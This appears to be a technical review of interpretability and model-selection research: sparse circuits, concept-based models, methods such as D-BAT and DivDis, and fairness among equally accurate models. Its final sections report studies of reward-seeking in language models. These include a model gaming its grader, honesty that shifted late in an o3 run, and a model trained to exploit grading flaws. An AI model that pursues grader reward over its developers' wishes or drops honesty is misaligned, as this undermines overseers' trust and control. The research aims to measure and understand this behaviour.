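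To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to work out from earlier code whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they then pruned the trained model to find a small circuit that could do the task on its own. They gave an on-off switch to every neuron and to every channel through which a layer reads or writes information, and trained the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of parts left on. Switching a part off fixed its activation at its average value. The circuit had to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They measured its size by counting the nonzero weights connecting its parts.

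Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Switching off only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on that circuit's task.

### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections, few enough to describe completely:

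1. In the first layer, one neuron responds positively to either kind of opening quotation mark. A second neuron responds positively to a double mark and negatively to a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from that position to the end of the string. A positive signal favours a double closing mark, and a negative signal favours a single one.

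If the head gives the opening mark 90% of its attention, it passes on 0.9 when the second neuron's signal is 1 and −0.9 when it is −1. The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

A second circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, allowed a stricter test. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, so the same brackets give a smaller average in a longer text. Two opening brackets give 0.2 among ten tokens but 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. The researchers predicted that the full model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar capability made the same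 mistake.

Correctly predicting a new failure is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit is. However, Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. On harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several parts of the model that also had other functions.

### Does the full model use these circuits?

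In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though on one of the three tasks the advantage was smaller, and some sparse models had no advantage.

The pruning method could also produce circuits that the full model doesn't use. Drori used it to look for a circuit that continues a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, where the normal continuation would be "he" or "she". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about ten parts.

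In another task, the right pronoun matched the first of two names, and the names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore match the gender of the first name or choose the opposite gender to the second. When both names had the same gender, one full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must have relied on the first name. Many circuits pruned from this model gave the right pronoun almost no probability, so they had relied on the second name. Both kinds of circuit fit the pruning examples, just as different models can fit the same training data.

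Drori attributes this to the pruning rather than the sparse training. The experiments also set deleted parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which Drori thinks may give larger but more faithful circuits. The 16-fold difference therefore might not hold under a stricter pruning method.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided the problem by studying single weights in the whole model. They deleted a weight and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to identify where the weight matters, and the researchers kept the best one. They tested it by restoring the weight only at the places it identified. The function passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. One weight in the model from Gao and colleagues mattered at the words "import"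 and "from", and restoring it there undid all the damage.

The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
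| Dense, Pythia 70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The strictest test gives lower figures for sparse models than the 12% to 31% in the paper's abstract, but it shows the clearest difference between sparse and dense models. Because the test doesn't depend on pruning a circuit, this difference is good evidence that sparse training itself makes weights easier to interpret. Drori's two models share an architecture but may differ in loss, so the result isn't evidence about equal performance. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the test, though some of these may have clear roles that a function of a few nearby tokens can't express. A successful description also gives only when a weight matters, not what it does.

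Circuits in ordinary models may be less tangled than researchers once thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that ordinary neurons describe circuits as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks trained to split a model's activations into simpler features. The finding weakens the case for retraining a model just to get sparse circuits, but it doesn't show that ordinary circuits are as small as those in weight-sparse models.

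### The cost of matching the loss

Gao and colleagues varied the total size of their models and the number of nonzero weights separately. At a fixed total size, deleting more weights made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Increasing the total size while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss, because those weights could go in more places.

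A sparse transformer is one possible weight setting of its full-sized architecture, which reaches a lower loss with more nonzero weights. The sparse model is therefore outside the architecture's Rashomon set when the loss tolerance is tight. It matches the loss of a dense model only because the comparison uses a weaker one.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. This is partly because an Nvidia H100 processor performs about 989 trillion operations per second on large, regular blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the units that can work efficiently with scattered weights. Training also calculates a gradient for every weight, including the zeros, and leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Better methods could reduce some of this waste, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient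 as dense ones.

They also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the cost of training "terrible" and says the team accepts the drawback of having to train a new model in return for very clean circuits.

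Researchers could avoid losing capability by keeping the dense model and using a sparse one to explain it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", simple functions that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect, and the evidence for this approach is still preliminary.

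### Named concepts in an 8-billion-weight model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Guide Labs left the transformer's weights dense and made only its last step readable. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and can do so in any order within a block, whereas most language models always predict the next token.

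At each position, a transformer produces a list of numbers, h, from which its output layer calculates a score for every possible token. Steerling splits this list into three parts:

h = k + u + r.

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of directions, one for each of 33,732 named concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". Each weight is how active that concept is. The second part, u, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 concepts that the model learns without names. The third part, r, is what remains. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each token's score is exactly the sum of three contributions, one from each part. A score of 10 might consist of 3 from named concepts, 6 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder.

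Training needs concept labels, so the company built an automatic system that labelled about 11 billion passages of text. One extra loss term rewards the model for recognising the labelled concepts. A second trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones miss, and a third discourages overlap between the two groups. Training also switches off the remainder at random so that the model relies on it less.

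The concept bottlenecks of the previous section compute the answer from the concept scores alone, but in Steerling information can also reach the answer through the remainder, r. Since r is h minus the other two parts, the three always add up to h, so the split doesn't restrict what the finished model can compute. Losing little capability is therefore less surprising than it would be for a strict bottleneck.

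### How much passes through the remainder?

Madsen and colleagues measure this by adding up the absolute values of the three contributions to a token's score and calculating the share that comes from concepts. That share was 85% after the main training, 88% after a further stage and 89% after training to follow instructions. The other 11% to 15% came from the remainder.

The measure counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so it would be 90% in the example above, although named concepts supply only 30% of the score. It can also understate the remainder's influence when contributions cancel out. If named concepts contribute 5, unnamed ones −4 and the remainder 1, the measure is 90%, but the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2.

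Removing the remainder would bring the share to 100%. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model, with about a billion weights, but kept the remainder because removing it greatly reduced the model's capability. This suggests that the concepts, including the unnamed ones, couldn't represent all the information the model needed.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary and concept-based versions of next-token and diffusion language models. They tried several model sizes at each of four compute budgets and estimated the best loss for each budget. This comes close to the matched-compute comparison that an engineer needs.

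They modeled the loss as proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute. Adding concepts changed the fitted α from 0.060 to 0.070 for next-token models and from 0.053 to 0.072 for diffusion models. They describe the effect as a small, fixed offset, not a penalty that grows with scale.

A larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute increases. With 1,000 times the compute, it would fall by 34% in the ordinary next-token models and by 38% in the concept-based ones. The concept-based models probably improve faster because the smallest ones start at a disadvantage, as Madsen and colleagues also suggest, so they may not keep gaining on the ordinary models indefinitely. The concept module contains about 89% of the weights in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling.

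In the paired experiments, the largest run used only 17 times as much compute as the smallest for ordinary models and 31 times as much for concept-based ones, although the paper describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and there is no matching ordinary model trained on the same data. The best-fitting formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, but the actual loss was 2.72. That error is about nine times the difference in loss between the OLMo-2 models in the first section, which noticeably differed in ability after fine-tuning. The experiments therefore give no sign that interpretability reduces capability more as models grow, but they can't rule out a moderate reduction at 8 billion weights.

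### Comparison with other open models

Madsen and colleagues had no ordinary model that was otherwise identical to Steerling, so they compared it with other developers' open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores on seven tests for the base models, and on six tests, some of them different, for the models after training to follow instructions.

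| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's base model scores about 11% below the other base models' average of 57.8, close to the 10% gap that Madsen and colleagues report. After instruction training, the gap is 26%. Steerling's base model beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B, but both are much older, and most of Steerling's training text comes from a collection published in 2025.

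The comparison matches neither loss nor compute, so it can't show how much the concepts reduce capability. Steerling's lower scores could come from its smaller compute budget or its diffusion design. Madsen and colleagues also found that their training text contained too little mathematics and code, and that hiding too many tokens late in training damaged the model's factual knowledge. Training on a further 150 billion tokens repaired much of the damage.

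### What the developer measured

Guide Labs both built Steerling and chose the four measures of its interpretability. It reports that all four improved with scale, but training directly targets three of them: recognising concepts, keeping named and unnamed concepts separate, and relying little on what neither kind captures. For the fourth, a language model rated how well the tokens each concept favours match its name, and Steerling scored about 3.8 out of 5. Instruction training improved this score slightly but nearly doubled the measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts.

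None of the four measures tests whether people can use the concepts to predict the model's answers or find its mistakes. The split also covers only the last step, so a user can see that a concept raised a token's score, but not how the transformer determined that the concept applied. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't make the whole model understandable.

Steering tests the concepts more directly by adding a concept's direction to the model's activations. If the direction means what its name suggests, the text should then express the concept. This worked only partly after the main training, because steering made the text less fluent and some concepts never became active, however strong the steering. Madsen and colleagues then trained the model on 10 billion more tokens, once without and once with short phases that taught it to respond to steering. Average accuracy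 on five tests was 52.0% without these phases and 51.9% with them. A combined score for expressing the concept and writing well, with a maximum of 2, rose from 1.09 to 1.19.

### Selection among equals or a purchase?

The steering experiment is the clearest case here of choosing between equally accurate solutions, because the two models started from the same point and had nearly the same training and accuracy. The gain was modest, though, and it made the model easier to control rather than to understand.

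A rough calculation suggests that training a model with sparse weights means giving up a large reduction in loss. If a dense model's loss falls with compute as it did in the ordinary next-token models of Madsen and colleagues, 100 times the compute lowers it by 24% and 1,000 times by 34%. Starting from a loss of 2, spending that extra compute on a sparse model instead gives up a reduction of about 0.5 to 0.7. Those experiments used web text instead of Python, so the true figure may differ. Better training methods may also narrow the gap, as they did for pruning, but hardware would still handle scattered weights less efficiently.

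Steerling appears to lose much less capability, but it also gains less interpretability. Its developers left a remainder and unnamed concepts in the model, and capability suffered when they tried to do without the remainder. They describe their method as constraining the Rashomon set, because every training run must use the same set of named concepts. This makes explanations from different runs easier to compare, but two runs could still rely on different concepts from that set for the same prediction, and they may learn different unnamed ones.

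Neither approach has produced a highly capable model whose workings people understand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and how well people understand them may widen as models grow. They are also unsure whether current methods are adequate for the failures that matter most for safety and that behavioural tests can miss, such as deception. The circuits researchers have fully traced in weight-sparse models do much simpler things, such as closing a quotation mark.

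## Can training choose how a network behaves beyond its test data?

An engineer can inspect a network to see whether it has fewer weights or more readable parts, but its behaviour on inputs that the usual test leaves out is harder to check. Networks with nearly equal test scores can differ widely on those inputs, as the fine-tuned BERT models did on sentences with subject and object swapped. The training data don't determine which behaviour is right, so someone has to supply that information. Methods for choosing the behaviour differ mainly in what information they need and how much.

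### Marking the inputs that shouldn't matter

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model meant to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients needed care most urgently. The model had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. This fitted the records because patients with asthma had received better care, but a doctor would know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

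Their method lets an expert mark, for each training example, the inputs that should have no influence. Training then minimises

prediction loss + λ₁ Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ Σ (weight)².

Here g is the input gradient, the rate at which the sum of the logarithms of the network's class probabilities changes as one input changes. A is 1 for marked inputs and 0 for the rest. A marked input with a g of 3 adds 9λ₁ to the loss, while one that has no effect on these probabilities adds nothing.

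Ross and colleagues tested this on five-by-five-pixel images in two classes, which a network could tell apart using either of two rules. In the first class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the second class, neither was true. With ordinary training, networks learned the corner rule from every random start, so training from more starts and picking one network would probably never have produced the top-row rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant produced it, using about 1,000 marked images, 5% of the data, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

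When no expert has marked inputs, the method can search for alternatives. It trains one network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains a second network that has to avoid them, and repeats. An expert can then compare a few finished networks, which is much less work than marking examples. On the small images, the second network used the top row, and the third did no better than guessing because there was no third rule to find.

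This only separates rules that use different inputs. A digit's colour and shape may both reveal which digit it is, but they occupy the same pixels, so marking those pixels would penalise both.

### Training two networks to disagree

Two methods from 2022, D-BAT and DivDis, compare networks by what they predict instead of which inputs they use. Suppose every labelled training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A network can classify them all correctly by recognising either the animal or the background, but the two kinds of network would disagree on a photograph of a cow on sand. Suppose the engineer also has some unlabelled photographs like that. Both methods train networks that fit the labelled photographs but make different predictions on the unlabelled ones, and the engineer then picks one of these networks.

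D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced, trains the first network normally. It trains the second to minimise the usual loss plus α times an agreement penalty, added up over the unlabelled examples:

−ln(p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second networks give to "camel". If the first network goes by the background, it might give a cow on sand a p of 0.9. The penalty is 1.71 if the second network also says 0.9, but only 0.20 if it says 0.1. The second network can reach 0.1, and still fit the training photographs, by looking at the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this happens in an idealised case with two yes-or-no cues that always match in training. If the first network uses only one cue, and the unlabelled examples contain only combinations missing from training, the best second network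 uses only the other cue.

DivDis trains its networks together, as separate output layers on top of shared earlier layers. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, point out that a network can disagree with another on every unlabelled example just by reversing its answers, while still relying on the same cue. They therefore penalise mutual information, which measures how much one network's answer reveals about the other's. Their loss is

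training losses + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × imbalance,

where the last term discourages a network from giving nearly all the unlabelled examples the same answer.

The unlabelled photographs determine which method finds the network that relies on the animal. The table compares this network's predictions with those of a network that relies on the background.

| Unlabelled photographs | Agreement | Mutual information | Method that favours this pair |
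|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on sand and camels on grass, equally often | 0% | 0.69 (the maximum) | D-BAT |
| All four combinations, equally often | 50% | 0 | DivDis |

In the second case, D-BAT also penalises agreement on cows on grass, where the training labels require both networks to give the same answer.

### Results and the number of labels

Pagliardini and colleagues trained two networks with D-BAT on each of several tasks and kept the one that did better on labelled validation data. In these results, the unlabelled examples used in training came from the same source as the test data.

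| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour matches the label only in training | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Cars and trucks, each joined to a digit that matches only in training | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Tumours in images from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Land birds and water birds on various backgrounds | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Everyday objects in a new style of picture | 50.4% | 51.1% |

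The gains were largest where a misleading cue matched the label perfectly in training, and they depended on suitable unlabelled data. When the unlabelled images for the second task showed other things, such as frogs and cats, accuracy was only 58.0%. Training networks to disagree may also slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary data. On five CIFAR-10 categories, four D-BAT networks together scored 91.2%, compared with 92% for four independently trained ones.

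Lee and colleagues made the bird task harder by keeping only water birds on water and land birds on land in the training data. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background a network handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, while training two networks independently and choosing between them in the same way reached 36.0%. Choosing between the independently trained networks hardly helped because neither had learned to classify images by the bird.

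By default, DivDis chooses between two networks using labels for the 16 examples on which they disagree most. Few labels are enough because, with two classes, exactly one network is right whenever the two disagree. If the better network is right on 90% of the disputed examples, one label identifies it 90% of the time, and a majority of five labels does so 99% of the time. On the task with cars, trucks and digits, one label was enough. On the harder bird task, DivDis did better with four labels than two rival methods did with 128.

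A person can sometimes choose between networks without new labels by looking at maps of the image regions each one relied on, but someone must again know which region ought to matter.

DivDis was less successful on a dataset of celebrity faces, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. An older method reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels, but only 40.6% when tuned on average accuracy.

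### Why disagreement isn't enough

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested both methods under the generous assumption that someone always picks the better network. D-BAT worked best when the misleading cue was wrong on every unlabelled example, and DivDis when it was wrong on half of them. Moving away from the best proportion reduced accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Without labels, an engineer can only estimate this proportion.

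They also proved that disagreement by itself guarantees very little. For 1,000 unlabelled examples with two classes, there can be 1,999 labellings that are each right on at most half the examples. Any two of these labellings disagree on at least half the examples. A flexible enough network could produce any of them while fitting the training data. D-BAT and DivDis do better in practice because the architecture and earlier training make some labellings much easier to learn than others.

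The results therefore depend heavily on the network. Using the second-best architecture or pre-training method instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and the best choice differed between datasets. Training more than two networks didn't make up for this. With the second-best network on the bird task, D-BAT scored 57.1% whether it trained two networks or five.

In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed the unlabelled images. With one set of images, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using a ResNet-18. With the other set, the simple network reached 55.4% and the ResNet-18 reached 77.0%. An engineer therefore can't choose a network without considering which unlabelled data will be used with it.

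Pagliardini and colleagues had already noted that the method can also fail when the unlabelled images look different from the training images. The second network may learn to tell the two collections apart and reverse its answers on one of them, satisfying the penalty without learning a new cue.

### Choosing a fairer model

Two equally accurate models can distribute their mistakes differently between groups. Suppose each model wrongly refuses 20 of 200 loan applicants, who belong to two groups of 100. The first wrongly refuses 15 from one group and 5 from the other, while the second wrongly refuses 10 from each.

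Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that a developer can often reduce discrimination in this way without giving up accuracy. They think developers of lending models face legal pressure to look for the least discriminatory of the equally accurate models. They cite several studies that improved fairness without reducing accuracy, and work by Rodolfa and colleagues in which the most accurate models differed in how unequally they treated demographic groups.

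D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models that were almost equally accurate but differed in gender stereotyping. Choosing the least stereotyped model instead of the most stereotyped one would have roughly halved the correlation between the model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each job.

Black and colleagues warn that a developer could use the same freedom to hide intentional discrimination. An applicant rejected by the chosen model can also ask why the lender didn't use an equally accurate one that would have approved the loan. Black and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Pauline Kim's reply that no one is entitled to a particular model, so choosing a less discriminatory one takes nothing away from anybody.

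An apparent gain in fairness may also be due to luck. Parikh cites Cooper and colleagues (2024) as showing that the way researchers select models can produce apparent improvements in fairness (this is a different Cooper from the one who proved the theorem on perfect fits). Suppose 100 models all approve one group 10 percentage points more often than another, but each measurement of that gap has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The model with the smallest measured gap will typically appear to have a gap of only about 2.5 points, but its gap among new applicants will still be 10. In practice, developers test every model on the same people, so the errors are partly shared and the apparent improvement would be smaller. Measuring the chosen model again on new data would show that the improvement was due to chance.

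### Language models with equal loss

Language models with the same pre-training loss can perform differently on later tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues produced such differences in three ways: by continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling, by using a larger model, and by changing the training algorithm. A larger model belongs to a different model class, so only the other two methods choose among models in the same Rashomon set. Among models with equal loss, those in flatter regions of the loss landscape tended to do better on later tasks.

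The OLMo-2 experiments of Han and colleagues suggest that this matters for ordinary text too, since the run with the lowest loss was not the best starting point for fine-tuning. In this case the missing information is what people will use the model for. A developer can supply it by fine-tuning each candidate on a few representative tasks and comparing the results. This takes more work than comparing their losses, and the candidate that does best may not be the best for tasks unlike those tested.

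### Equal reward, different aims

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, a grader scores it, and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. The score, called the reward, may not determine what the model learns to pursue. For example, one agent received a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

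*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar ambiguity in language models. It calls a model reward-seeking if the model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model behaves just like one that follows the developers' wishes as long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers want. In one test, a model was asked for a random odd number, but stray text indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

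To separate the two possibilities, the researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned them on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the developer prefers them.

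If the shares are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the developer would have a negative gap. If merely reading about comprehensions makes both copies use them more, the increase cancels out of the gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. When they set other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gaps stayed small. They also tested honesty, using documents that implied the grader rewards either finishing a task no matter what or admitting failure. In one test, finishing the task required breaking a promise, and in another, refusing to falsify a report had bad consequences. The model's beliefs about the grader had little effect on its honesty early in the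 run but a large effect late in the run.

They checked the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. Training a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to exploit flaws in its grading raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points. They also trained three models to please the user, the grader or the developer, and on short programming tasks the measure correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. This is good evidence that the gap reflects a real tendency. But the stages of the o3 run weren't matched for reward, so the study shows how one run changed, not how much equally rewarded models differ. It also doesn't offer a way to train a model that isn't reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising bad behaviour may only change what a model believes the grader rewards.

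### Which traits does reinforcement learning spread?

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, to show how the same rewards can spread different traits. If each possible answer either has a trait or doesn't, one training step changes the trait's frequency by

Cov(ω, s),

where ω is the factor by which an answer's probability changes and s is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 otherwise. The covariance is positive when answers with the trait gain more probability than the others.

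Take a model that gives four answers equally often. Two of the answers earn a reward, and two have some trait. A training step multiplies the probability of each rewarded answer by 1.2 and of each unrewarded answer by 0.8, so the share of rewarded answers rises from 50% to 60%. If the rewarded answers are also the two with the trait, the covariance between the trait and the multiplier is 0.1, and the trait's share also rises to 60%. If one rewarded and one unrewarded answer have the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait's share stays at 50%. The reward is the same in both cases. *Trait Hitchhiking* demonstrates this in a small simulated model, where changing only which answers had the trait altered the trait's course during training but not the reward's.

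Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common and tests it on several training methods and models.

The variety of training may be one such pressure. The forum post *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

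A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each of 1,000 training steps makes a successful strategy 1% more common relative to the alternatives. With a single environment, a strategy that works only there grows as much as one that works everywhere, by a factor of about 21,000. If the steps are divided equally among ten environments, the general strategy still grows by the same factor, but each specialised one gets only 100 steps and grows by a factor of only 2.7. The general strategy can therefore start thousands of times rarer than the others and still overtake them.

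*Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in a toy model. Reward-seeking that was rarer at the start still became dominant by the end if training was varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability required multiplying the variety by about the same factor. The o3 measurements are compatible with this hypothesis but don't test it, because they come from a single run, not from a comparison of runs with more and less varied training.
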